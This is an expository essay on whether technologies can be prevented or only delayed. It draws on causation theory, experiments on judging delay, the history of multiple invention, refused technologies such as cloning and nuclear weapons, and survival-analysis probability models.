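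In the story with the dry April, lightning is due to strike in both May and June, and one would have to remove both strikes to save the forest. Without the May strike, removing the June strike would have been enough, so the May lightning made the fire more secure. In the story with the rain, the May storm can't start a fire, and removing the June strike is enough to save the forest. Without the rain, one would have had to remove the May strike as well, so the rain made the fire *less* secure, even though the forest burned. According to the theory, we call something a cause of an event only if it made the event more secure. If it made the event less secure, we say that the event happened in spite of it.

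Sometimes security doesn't change. Suppose Suzy pulls a lever that sends a train down the shorter of two tracks, and it arrives at noon instead of 12:05. The other track was just as reliable, so pulling the lever didn't affect whether the train would arrive.

| What changed | The event came | It became | What people tend to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning in May, after a dry April | Earlier | More secure | The lightning caused the fire |
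| Rain in April | Later | Less secure | The forest burned in spite of the rain |
| The teaching timetable | Earlier | Less secure | Suzy went in spite of the change |
| The antidote | Later | More secure | The antidote caused Billy's death |
| The railway lever | Earlier | Neither | The lever had nothing to do with whether the train arrived |

The obvious way to bring an event forward is to add a new way for it to happen, so hasteners usually make the event more secure. Delayers usually make it less secure, because they tend to block the route that would have produced it first. The timetable and the antidote are exceptions to this pattern.

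The theory relies on our intuitions about which differences are large and which are small, and these can be unreliable. In the antidote case, keeping Billy alive seems to require removing both the bite and the antidote. But he would also have lived if his body had tolerated the antidote, and someone could reasonably consider that a small change. Such judgments are even harder with technology. For example, it is hard to say whether a world in which three companies go bankrupt is further from ours than one in which two governments sign a treaty.

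Martin would probably object to putting everything on one scale. Hacking invited readers to rate from one to five how contingent they thought science was, and Martin answers that people who disagree about this mostly disagree over what could have been different and what it depended on. A technology might survive the loss of any one company but not a world war, and knowing both facts is more useful than having one figure for its security.

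### Applying the test to a policy

In a version of the earlier flying taxi example, only two companies can build the taxis. Without intervention, one would start selling rides in 2030 and the other in 2032. The regulator wants no flying taxis before 2032 and can achieve this in several ways.

The regulator could permanently refuse the first company a licence. The second company would still start in 2032, but if it ran out of money there would be no flying taxis. Or the regulator could make both companies carry out two years of noise tests. The first company would then start in 2032 and the second in 2034, and flying taxis would be about as hard to prevent as before. Or it could ask both companies to wait until 2032 and spend the time building landing pads and training pilots at public expense. By then half a dozen other companies might be able to enter the business.

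All three policies delay flying taxis by exactly two years. The licence refusal makes them easier to stop, the noise tests make little difference, and the landing pads make them much harder to stop. Comparing only the length of the delays would miss these differences.

A policy can also bring a technology forward and still make it easier to prevent, as the timetable did with Suzy's trip. If a ban takes effect in 2031, a company that planned to launch in 2032 might try to launch in 2030 instead. If it doesn't launch before the ban takes effect, it can't launch at all.

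So to test whether people can prevent an outcome or only move it, one can ask:

1. What exactly is the outcome, and is its date part of the description?
2. By what routes could it come about?
3. Which of these routes would the policy close, which would it merely slow down, and would it open any new ones?
4. What else would have to change for no route to be left, and could anybody bring that about?

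If somebody could close every route to an outcome, the outcome isn't inevitable, though it may still be very likely. If there is always a route left that people can't close, they can only move the outcome. The people who can close one route may not be able to close the others, so the answer depends a good deal on whose choices we consider.

People can easily get the second question wrong by listing only the routes that somebody is already following. In the story with the dry April, the June lightning had no effect because the forest had already burned, so an observer who saw only what happened would have no reason to mention it. Similarly, a company that drops a project because a rival succeeded first leaves little trace in the history of the technology, but it might have completed the project if the rival had failed.

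### Can one tell by watching?

If a technology hasn't appeared after a policy takes effect, its absence so far doesn't show whether it is late or will never arrive.

Biologists had this problem with bacteria, but unlike historians, they could repeat the process from the same starting point. Beatty describes an experiment that Richard Lenski and his students run, in which they started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical conditions. The food included citrate, which *E. coli* was known for being unable to use. After 30,000 generations, none of the populations had evolved the ability to live on it, but by 31,500 generations, one had.

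There were two possible explanations. A very rare mutation might have come up in one population and would come up in the other eleven if the researchers waited long enough, so the difference was only temporary. Or this population might already have changed in ways that made the last step possible for it and not for the others. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they thawed ancestors of the successful population from before it could use citrate and let them evolve again many times. The ability to use citrate appeared repeatedly, which suggests that earlier accidents had prepared that population for the last step. This result doesn't prove that the other eleven would never have evolved the ability.

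Historians can't rerun the past, so they rely on rougher comparisons, such as between countries that adopted a technology and countries that refused it. Ordinary observers often have even less evidence, because they see only one sequence of events and have to guess what would otherwise have happened.

Gong and colleagues' aeroplane and strawberry experiments tested how well people do this. In the 30-second videos, an event occurred about every 1.5 seconds until an alarm sounded. In some clips, nothing changed after the alarm. In others, the experimenters altered some of the later events, mostly those due about six seconds after the alarm, by adding events, deleting them, or halving or doubling the time between the alarm and the event. Each participant saw 25 clips, five of each type, and chose one of five answers for each.

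An air show might generate extra flights, while a storm forecast for later in the day might hasten flights that were leaving anyway. Participants got a short written explanation of each option and no practice or feedback. The second experiment used timelines instead of videos. In both experiments, random guessing would have been correct 20% of the time.

| What the experimenters did | Right answers, video | Right answers, timeline |
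|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 75% |
| Added events | 41% | 43% |
| Deleted events | 42% | 59% |
| Made events earlier | 41% | 63% |
| Made events later | 45% | 55% |

People did better than chance on every type, so they can tell these causes apart to some extent. But they often confused extra events with early ones, and deleted events with late ones. When the experimenters had added events to a video, 41% of the answers were right and 37% were "hastening", a difference that was not statistically significant. When they had deleted events, the shares of right answers and "delaying" answers also did not differ significantly. The timelines helped, though hardly at all with added events, and the most common wrong answer for each type was still the other type in its pair.

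This is because each pair looks the same at first. Whether someone has cancelled flights or postponed them, fewer planes take off right after the alarm. Postponed flights leave later, which causes a period with more take-offs than usual that Gong and colleagues call a rebound. If the flights were cancelled, take-offs just return to normal. Their best model of people's answers assumes that people look for an initial dip or peak and then check whether the opposite follows. It fitted better than a model that compared the rate of events from moment to moment.

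People would also see a dip without a rebound if the postponed flights left after the video ended, so "delaying" could be a sensible answer even when the experimenters had deleted events. Gong and colleagues also suggest that people watching the videos saw a rebound that wasn't there, because the normal rate may look fast after a few long gaps between take-offs. People made fewer of these mistakes with the timelines, but a timeline also stops after thirty seconds, so it can't rule out a longer delay.

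During the video experiment, people got better with practice at recognising added events, deleted events and unchanged clips, even though nobody told them whether they were right. They didn't get noticeably better at recognising events that came early or late.

These results support few conclusions about politics. The participants had no stake in the answers, and nobody was trying to persuade them. The experimenters also admit that they chose rather arbitrarily how the delays would work. The clue participants had to look for, the rebound, exists only when there are many similar events, but a technology is first invented only once. If it hasn't appeared after ten years of a ban, there is no earlier rate to compare those years with. The clue might be of some use after a technology exists, when one can see whether sales that fell during a ban rise above their earlier level after the ban ends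 or only return to it.

Participants in the experiments distinguished "prevented" from "delayed" without training, so when people mix up the two in public debate, it is less likely to be because they lack the ideas. The way the question is asked may matter more. Gong and colleagues describe earlier work by Greville and Buehner in which people rated how harmful a treatment was to bacteria. They rated it as harmful if more bacteria died over five days, and also if the same number died but more of them died early. The single scale from good to bad did not separate causing deaths from hastening them. A poll on whether a law would be good or bad at keeping a technology out could also hide the difference between preventing its arrival and delaying it.

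A single policy can delay some cases of an outcome and prevent others. Gong and colleagues give the example of a measure meant to delay a disease outbreak, which may also reduce the number of people who eventually catch the disease.

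## What the history of invention shows

Nobody can rerun history. The nearest substitute is a case where two people make the same invention while knowing little or nothing of each other's work, because each shows roughly what would have happened without the other. Sociologists call such a case a *multiple discovery*, or a *multiple*.

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office, a few hours apart. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) puts Bell first, while Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) puts Gray first. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to extract aluminium with an electric current, within about a month of each other by Kelly's reckoning. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each got a jet engine running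 between 1937 and 1939, though the exact dates vary by account.

### How common are multiples?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and six claimed to have run the first electric railway. Kelly quotes Ogburn and Thomas as asking, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

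Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961. He noticed that the idea was itself a multiple discovery, since people had been pointing out the pattern independently of one another since the early nineteenth century. Merton (1963) counts historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among them. According to a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once, rather than multiples, need explaining.

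His best evidence came from Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left many of his results unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of Cavendish's work, so these discoveries did not depend on him.

Other evidence for Merton's thesis is weaker. Kelly points out that many multiples leave no trace, because people stop when they learn that somebody else is ahead. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recorded doing this. It surely happens often. But if we treat discoveries made only once as multiples that were cut short, they support the thesis just as discoveries made twice do, and hardly any record could count against it.

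Lists of examples also can't show how common multiples are, since nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries with only one discoverer. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten before they were done. In structural biology, where teams usually deposit a protein's structure in a shared database before they publish it, a study of the years 1999 to 2017 found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. For patents, Clancy gets a far lower figure of about 0.02%. Until 2013 the US patent office had to decide who came first when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it issued 1,329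 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with some 6.3 million successful applications.

These numbers suggest that for most discoveries, nobody else is close to making the same one. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2–3% a year, an idea its author drops will more likely than not go unpublished for twenty years. Clancy warns that the chance may not stay constant, since later knowledge could make a missed idea either easier or harder to discover.

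Potter got a very different result by looking only at famous inventions. He took about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970 and checked whether anyone else had worked on the same thing. In 105 cases, someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one person succeeded or nearly did. He tried to leave out copies. For example, he didn't count Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, because Hancock apparently started from a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

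The two results are compatible if important problems attract more people, and there is evidence that they do. In the protein study, papers on structures that several teams had found received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has only a 12% chance of going twenty years without rediscovery. He worries more about ideas whose importance nobody sees until afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter thinks this danger may be small, since his list includes such ideas, but he calls his evidence for this weak.

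Some writers overstate how common simultaneous invention is, even among famous inventions. Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show two or more independent teams inventing "almost all of them" at about the same time. Potter found no second effort of any kind for 85 of his 190 inventions. He may have missed some, because failed inventors leave poor records, but his 38% is still far below "almost all".

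*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) offers a much larger count, covering science as a whole. It searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. It found that breakthroughs do come as multiples, as Merton argued, but not in the pattern his model predicts. Merton's model treats discovery as a lottery in which many researchers each have a small chance of success, so the number of finders per discovery should follow a Poisson distribution. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found this pattern in 1,546 historical cases. The 2025 study instead found a long tail, with a few discoveries having far more finders than a lottery would produce. That would make sense if researchers crowd into promising areas. But the study's test for a multiple is loose, because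 two papers could displace the same reference without having made the same discovery.

We can't use any of these counts to estimate what share of possible inventions people eventually make, because Potter's list includes only things that somebody invented.

### What a short gap shows

Bell and Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the patent office on the same day in February 1876. If Bell had been ill, Gray's papers would still have arrived that day, so Bell's filing probably brought the idea of the telephone forward by hours at most. The gap between two inventors gives a rough estimate of how much later the invention would have come without the first one. When the gap is short, the first inventor at most sped up its arrival.

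It is only a rough estimate, because someone can have an idea without turning it into something people can use. Gray's lawyer told him that the telephone "was not worth serious attention", and Gray gave up his claim. Potter wasn't sure whether to class Gray's work as a serious attempt or only a description. Without Bell, someone would still have had to raise the money and string the wires, and we don't know how long that would have taken. Kelly thinks it would have happened anyway, and names other people who had built working telephones years earlier. But those telephones came to nothing, which suggests that a working model was not enough.

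Multiples, in which two people independently invent the same thing, show that the invention didn't depend on either inventor alone. They don't show what would have happened if something both inventors relied on had been missing. Similarly, if two alarm clocks are plugged into the same socket and one breaks, the other will still wake the sleeper, but a power cut would silence both.

For example, Kelly describes research by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart on the nuclear programmes of the Second World War. Six teams separately found the four-factor formula, which helps physicists work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will keep going. Three teams were in the United States, and there was one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Secrecy kept most of them from learning from one another. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable at that time, since if one team had missed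 it, five others would have found it.

That argument is convincing about the loss of any one team. But all six had learned their physics from the same journals before the war and were working on a problem that had suddenly become important to governments. If physicists had discovered nuclear fission twenty years later, probably no teams would have been working on the formula in the early 1940s. Four of the teams mostly ignored the formula as mere theory, two used it in experiments, and only one of those two went on to build a weapon.

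The transistor shows how much funding can matter after a discovery. Scientists at Bell Labs announced theirs in 1948, and by Kelly's account, two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris independently invented one about two months later. Westinghouse saw no market for transistors in France and closed the laboratory, while the United States invested heavily in semiconductors. If American companies and the American government had made the same choice as Westinghouse, the fact that two groups had invented the transistor would have done little to bring it into use.

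Laws can also affect all the inventors at once. If Congress had banned private telephone lines in 1875, the ban would have applied to Gray as much as to Bell.

### The knowledge that inventors share

A multiple shows that a result was easy to reach for people who already knew certain things and wanted to solve a certain problem. Someone who calls the result inevitable is usually making a stronger claim, that people who started with different knowledge and different questions would have reached it too. Collecting more multiples can't settle whether that claim is true, because the discoverers in each case nearly always had much the same education, instruments and problems. Hacking's warning about identical investigations applies here too.

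Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population and travelling widely in the tropics. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani asks what they would have discovered without those journeys. He adds that nobody knows how many ways there are to reach the same discovery. If there are many, it may not matter that Darwin and Wallace reached theirs in similar ways. Kelly believes others would have found natural selection even without Malthus, but he is guessing what people who didn't discover it would have done.

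The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, takes the argument furthest. He thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether we would have light bulbs if Edison had never lived. He would rather ask whether other cultures would have developed the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He separates three points at which the history of a technology could have gone differently:

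1. People may never acquire the knowledge of nature that the technology depends on.
2. They may have the knowledge but never turn it into a working technique.
3. They may have the technique but choose not to use it.

Multiples, which are inventions made independently by more than one person, are mostly evidence that once knowledge is widespread, someone will usually make the obvious use of it. They don't show that the knowledge itself had to appear. Mokyr thinks that without the West, humanity "would probably never have seen digital computers, antibiotics, or nuclear reactors", because Chinese, African and Aztec knowledge of nature was different from Western knowledge, though no worse.

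The claim that another civilisation would never have made these inventions is hard to support. Mokyr compares the West with places that rejected its influence or absorbed little of it, such as North Korea and parts of Papua New Guinea, and he admits that even these have felt its effects. At most, they show that people can go a long time without such inventions. Someone who believes that anyone can discover the regularities of nature could accept everything Mokyr says about the last five centuries and still expect another civilisation to make them within five thousand years.

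But Mokyr's argument limits what one can infer about a technology nobody has built yet. The history of multiples gives some reason to expect that several groups could build it if the necessary knowledge already exists and is widespread, but it helps much less if the technology depends on knowledge nobody has.

### Societies that developed apart

Kelly offers three kinds of evidence that technology follows a set path: multiples, trends that continue despite attempts to shift them, and inventions that recur on separate continents. His example of a trend is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. It is weak evidence of inevitability, because chipmakers used the law as a target and spent enormous sums to meet it. Inventions that recur on separate continents would be better evidence if the people there didn't share their knowledge.

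People invented the blowgun separately in the Amazon and Southeast Asia. In both places, hunters live in thick forest with game overhead, where an arrow is easily lost. They pad the dart with fibre, poison the tip, and hold the tube with both hands close to the mouth. Farming is a more important case. Kelly reports a consensus that it began independently six times, with wheat, rice and maize each originating in a different place.

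Kelly also uses the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 with the Americas included, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere.

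Troeng's catalogue includes only innovations that appeared in all three regions, so it can't show how many appeared in one region and never in the others. Some of the order is also unavoidable, as Kelly says, because nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. He thinks other parts of the order have no such explanation, such as pottery always coming before metalwork. But a practical connection seems likely there too, since people who can build hot kilns are better placed to melt metal.

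Two societies can develop technologies in a similar order but thousands of years apart. China had paper money centuries before Europe. The similar order supports the claim that certain technologies tend to arrive eventually, but it does little to predict when. The evidence is also limited to fairly simple technologies. Ships had connected the continents by the time anyone built a steam engine, so industrialization has never happened twice independently.

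A later, partial separation came with the First World War, which largely cut off scientists on one side from those on the other. In a study Clancy describes, citations to enemy work fell by 85% as a share of the total. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two groups also began to work on increasingly different subjects, and the gap stopped growing only after the war.

During the Cold War, American mathematicians had limited contact with Soviet ones. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When Soviet mathematicians became easier to reach around 1990, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems. So a large, well-funded community can go decades without making a discovery that is within its reach. But Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics didn't clearly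 transform the quality of American work. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or each side had found them independently.

In a longer essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy weighs the research on both sides. The case for contingency is that inventors make new technologies largely by combining old ones, and they have tried very few of the many possible combinations. Technologies that get an early lead, often by luck, also attract more users and more research, which increases their lead. The case for inevitability is that perhaps only a few combinations are useful, nature's regularities are the same for everyone, and human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Clancy concludes that policy can have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major ones "will tend to show up eventually, in one way or another".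 This is a cautious version of the undated claim, and it leaves a good deal open, because two societies could both have electric power and still differ in most of what people care about.

### Inventions that came late

Many technologies arrived centuries after they became possible. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has asked why we waited so long for the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine. Crawford (2022) points out that the question makes sense only if the wait was abnormally long. A wait needs explaining only once the invention is technically possible and has a market.

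An invention can seem late only because the idea for it came early. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs built one. Potter thinks nobody could have made Lilienfeld's device work with the materials of the time. With shatterproof glass, the invention came before the demand. According to Pievani, the French chemist Édouard Bénédictus discovered it by dropping a flask in the early 1900s, then left it in a cupboard until cars created a need for it.

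It is harder to explain why people in Mesoamerica made so little use of the wheel. They made toys with wheels, so they knew how a wheel worked, but they had no carts or potter's wheels. Even on the roads the Maya built, people carried their loads on foot. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's essay against the idea that technology is beyond human control, quotes a description of these roads. They were often ten to twelve feet wide and paved with lime cement, and one ran almost straight for over sixty miles.

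A common explanation for why Mesoamericans didn't use carts is that they had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows and pull handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. These points weaken the explanation but don't refute it, because a handcart is much less useful than an ox cart, especially on steep or muddy ground. A society that would have gained little from wheels may have had good reason not to adopt them.

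Whichever explanation is right, the case illustrates Kelly's distinction between a thing existing once and people adopting it widely. Mesoamerica had the wheel but no wheeled transport until the Spanish brought it in the sixteenth century. Because they did, we can't know when, or whether, the Aztecs would have built carts on their own.

The example therefore counts heavily against the claim that a useful technology arrives promptly once people have the ingredients, but much less against the claim that it arrives eventually. Drago anticipates the second claim as a reply and calls it unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always ask for more time. That is true of any claim without a date and doesn't make it false, but showing that a technology will arrive eventually doesn't show that it will arrive soon.

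Late inventions are also poor evidence about inventions that never arrive. The bicycle is on Crawford's list because somebody finally built one. If there are equally useful machines that nobody has thought of, they can't be on anyone's list, so a list of late inventions will always make it look as though every invention eventually arrives.

Technologies can also disappear after they arrive, so a claim that one will arrive doesn't imply that people will keep it. Drago mentions a geared astronomical calculator that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

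People can also make a technology arrive early. Drago thinks the United States landed on the Moon decades before ordinary economic demand would have produced the technology. He makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. If he is right, political decisions can greatly speed up or delay a technology's arrival.

### Technologies that people have refused

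In most of the cases so far, nobody was trying to stop the technology. Where governments or scientists have tried, whether they succeeded depends on what counts as stopping it.

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone in the thirty years since scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two years of Dolly's birth in 1996, the Chicago physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone human beings. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001 and many other countries did the same, although the United States has no federal ban. In 2002 a company called Clonaid said that a cloned baby had been born, but it never offered any proof.

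Anyone who predicted in 1997 that cloned children were inevitable within ten years was wrong. We don't yet know whether people have prevented human cloning or only delayed it, or how much the bans have contributed. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have meant many failed pregnancies and a serious risk to any child who was born. Few people want a clone badly enough to accept that. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, which suggests that the technical obstacles are shrinking. If cloning became safe and cheap and there were still no human clones, we would have better evidence that the bans were working.

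**Nuclear weapons.** In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Brazil and South Korea looked into building their own and stopped.

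Kennedy was warning about what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the low number doesn't show that he was foolish. The efforts may have worked. Most countries signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of those that could most easily have built a bomb had American protection instead. Historians can argue about how much the treaty and American protection each mattered, but something kept the number far below what well-informed people feared.

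Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, uses the same history to argue the opposite. In a passage that Drago quotes, it says that many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. It concludes that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology with an overwhelming advantage but can't forgo it. That fits the fact that nobody prevented some country from getting nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain why Germany and Japan, which could build them, haven't. Mechanize could answer that they didn't need their own because an ally had them. That may be true, but then the advantage of having the weapon depended on political arrangements, which people can change.

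Drago also objects that counterexamples can't refute the argument, since whenever people give up a technology, one can say that its advantage wasn't decisive after all. Mechanize could answer this objection by naming the decisive technologies before anyone knows what will happen to them.

The world prevented the spread of nuclear weapons that Kennedy feared would happen in the 1970s. It is still unclear whether that spread has been prevented for good or only delayed, because a country that has gone sixty years without the bomb could start building one next year.

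**Heritable genome editing.** Scientists can now make changes to a human embryo's DNA that the resulting child could pass on to its own children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos in pregnancies until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

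The restraint delayed the first editing of a baby's genes by a few years at most. Fertility clinics still don't offer it as an ordinary treatment, and it is too early to say whether that outcome has been prevented or only delayed. A single scientist with a small team was enough to edit a baby's genes, but ordinary treatment would need many clinics, willing patients and governments that allow it, so far more people could stop it.

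## How to put numbers on whether and when

Someone who can't tell whether a ban has prevented a technology or only delayed it can still say how likely each is. That takes two numbers. One is the *eventual probability*, the chance that the outcome ever occurs, whatever the date. The other says how soon it would occur if it did. If $p$ is the eventual probability, then

$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = p \times F(t)$$

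where $F(t)$ is the chance that the outcome has occurred by time $t$, given that it occurs at some time. $F(t)$ starts at zero and climbs towards one, though it may take centuries.

Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 30% chance that somebody will sell a robot butler within twenty years. Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that such a robot is possible, and is certain that engineers will build it within twenty years if it is. Ben is sure that it will come some day, but gives a 30% chance that it comes that soon. For the next two hundred years, Ana would still say 30%, while Ben might say 99%. Someone who heard only their twenty-year figures would think they agree.

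Anyone who makes the undated claim has to set $p$ at one but can hold any view about $F$. A dated claim also requires setting $F(t)$ at one.

### Patients who never relapse

The formula comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for something to happen. Its older methods assume that every patient in a study will eventually have the event in question. That is reasonable for death, but wrong for relapse if a treatment cures some people. *Cure models* drop the assumption. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits the standard version to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. It divides patients into a share $1-p$ who will never relapse and a share $p$ who will relapse sooner or later. The share still free of relapse at time $t$ is then

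$$S(t) = (1-p) + p \times S_u(t)$$

where $S_u(t)$ is the share of the uncured who haven't relapsed yet. Since $S_u(t)$ is $1-F(t)$, the share who have relapsed by $t$ is $p \times F(t)$, as above. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) expresses "never" by giving cured patients an infinite relapse time.

A cured patient and one who will relapse next year can look the same today. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, call them "observationally indistinguishable". Researchers can estimate the cured share reliably only if they follow patients past the latest time an uncured patient could relapse. Because they don't know when that is, they usually look for a long flat stretch at the end of the survival curve, as *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) explains.

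Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with about seven years of data on adults with leukaemia. They counted three things as events: death, relapse, and finishing the first course of treatment without going into remission. Nobody had an event in the last year or more of the study, so the curve ended in a plateau, and the remaining patients were probably long-term survivors. When the researchers cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling and did not show where it would level out.

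Ending follow-up early can make the cured share look too large, because some patients who would relapse later are counted as cured. But the error doesn't always go in that direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study of six cancer trials, each analysed once early and once late, in which the early estimates of average survival were sometimes far off, in an unpredictable direction.

The problem is worse for a technology. A trial has many patients, and the ones who relapse show how quickly relapses come. A technology that nobody has built is like a single patient who hasn't relapsed yet, so there is no plateau to observe. The thirty years without a confirmed human clone fit "never" and "not yet" equally well. For a technology, then, $p$ is a judgement rather than a measured share, and the formula can only show whether someone's judgements are consistent with each other.

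### What a small yearly chance adds up to

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the outcome occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. If the rate is a constant $h$ per year, the chance of arrival within $t$ years is $1 - e^{-ht}$. At 2% a year, the chance is about 45% in thirty years and 86% in a hundred, and it approaches certainty over time. Someone who thinks the rate will always be 2% a year must therefore believe that the technology will eventually arrive, even though she should think it very unlikely to arrive in any particular year.

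The word "always" matters a great deal here. When the rate changes over time, the eventual probability depends on the total of all the yearly rates, out to infinity:

$$p = 1 - e^{-\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt}$$

If that total is infinite, $p$ is one, but if the rate falls fast enough, the total is finite and $p$ is less than one. For example, if the rate starts at 2% a year and falls smoothly, halving every ten years, the total is $0.02 \times 10/\ln 2$, or about 0.29, and the chance that the outcome ever occurs is about 25%.

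| Chance of arrival | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% a year | 18% | 45% | 86% | 100% |
| 2% a year at first, halving every ten years | 13% | 22% | 25% | 25% |

Two forecasters could agree about this year and nearly agree about this decade, yet disagree completely about whether the technology is bound to come, because they expect the rate to change differently over time. The rate might fall if funders lose interest after some failures, or if a ban becomes harder to repeal as people get used to it. It might rise as instruments get cheaper.

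Even a constant yearly chance of arrival doesn't make a technology certain to arrive if something else could end the search first. Suppose the technology has a 2% chance per year of arriving and humanity has a 0.1% chance per year of dying out. The chance that the technology comes first is $2/(2+0.1)$, or about 95%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the chance falls to 67%. Bostrom's condition that scientific and technological development doesn't cease excludes this risk.

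### Why a probability of one is not enough

If we ignore extinction and the rate stays at 2% a year forever, the probability that the technology eventually arrives is exactly one. Its arrival still isn't inevitable in the sense of happening in every possible future, because each year it has a 98% chance of not arriving, and the assumption doesn't require those failures to end.

If somebody tosses a coin forever, the probability that every toss comes up tails is zero, because it halves with each toss. Mathematicians say that heads will come up *almost surely*, but heads is not inevitable, because no toss has to come up heads. The earlier result about finitely branching trees supports the same distinction, because it gives every inevitable outcome a deadline that all futures meet. A technology with a constant arrival rate of 2% a year has no such deadline, since it has a 14% chance of not arriving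 within a hundred years and some chance of missing any later deadline.

Few people would bet differently on "certain" and "almost sure". A more practical difficulty is that a probability already includes a guess about what people will choose. A couple with tickets for tonight's opera may be 99% likely to go, but they can still choose to stay at home. An outcome can also be improbable and beyond anyone's control. An astronomer might give an asteroid a 1% chance of hitting the Earth next month, too soon for anyone to deflect it.

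Finding out whether people can prevent an outcome requires comparing its probability if they try with its probability if they don't. Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of arriving if governments leave it alone and a 20% chance if they ban it, and the chance of a ban is 5%. The technology's overall chance of arriving is then about 91%. That number is high mainly because a ban is unlikely, and it doesn't show that a ban would fail.

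The same comparison can separate a cause that affects whether a technology arrives from one that affects when. For example, a technology might have an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it is going to arrive, a constant rate of 5% a year. One policy might halve only the eventual probability, and another only the rate.

| Chance of arrival | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
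|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 31% | 62% | 79% | 80% |
| Eventual probability halved | 16% | 31% | 40% | 40% |
| Yearly rate halved | 18% | 42% | 73% | 80% |

For the first ten years, the two policies keep the technology out almost equally well, so a minister facing election in that time has little reason to care which one she chose. After a hundred years, one policy still has most of its effect, while the other has lost nearly all of it.

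### What thirty years without arrival shows

Waiting doesn't settle whether a technology will ever arrive, but it should change how likely one thinks it is. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of "never", given that nothing has happened by time $t$, is

$$P(\text{never} \mid \text{no arrival by } t) = \frac{1-p}{1 - p \times F(t)}$$

Somebody might start with a 20% chance that a technology never comes, and otherwise expect it to arrive at a rate of 5% a year. In a thousand worlds that match her beliefs, the technology never comes in 200. It eventually comes in the other 800, but in about 178 of these it still hasn't come after thirty years. So if thirty years pass without the technology, about 378 worlds remain possible, and it will never come in 200 of them. She should then put "never" at about 53%.

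If she had expected a rate of 1% a year, about 593 of the 800 worlds would still lack the technology after thirty years, and the probability of "never" would rise only to about 25%. She would have learned very little, because thirty years without the technology is roughly what she expected whether or not it would ever arrive.

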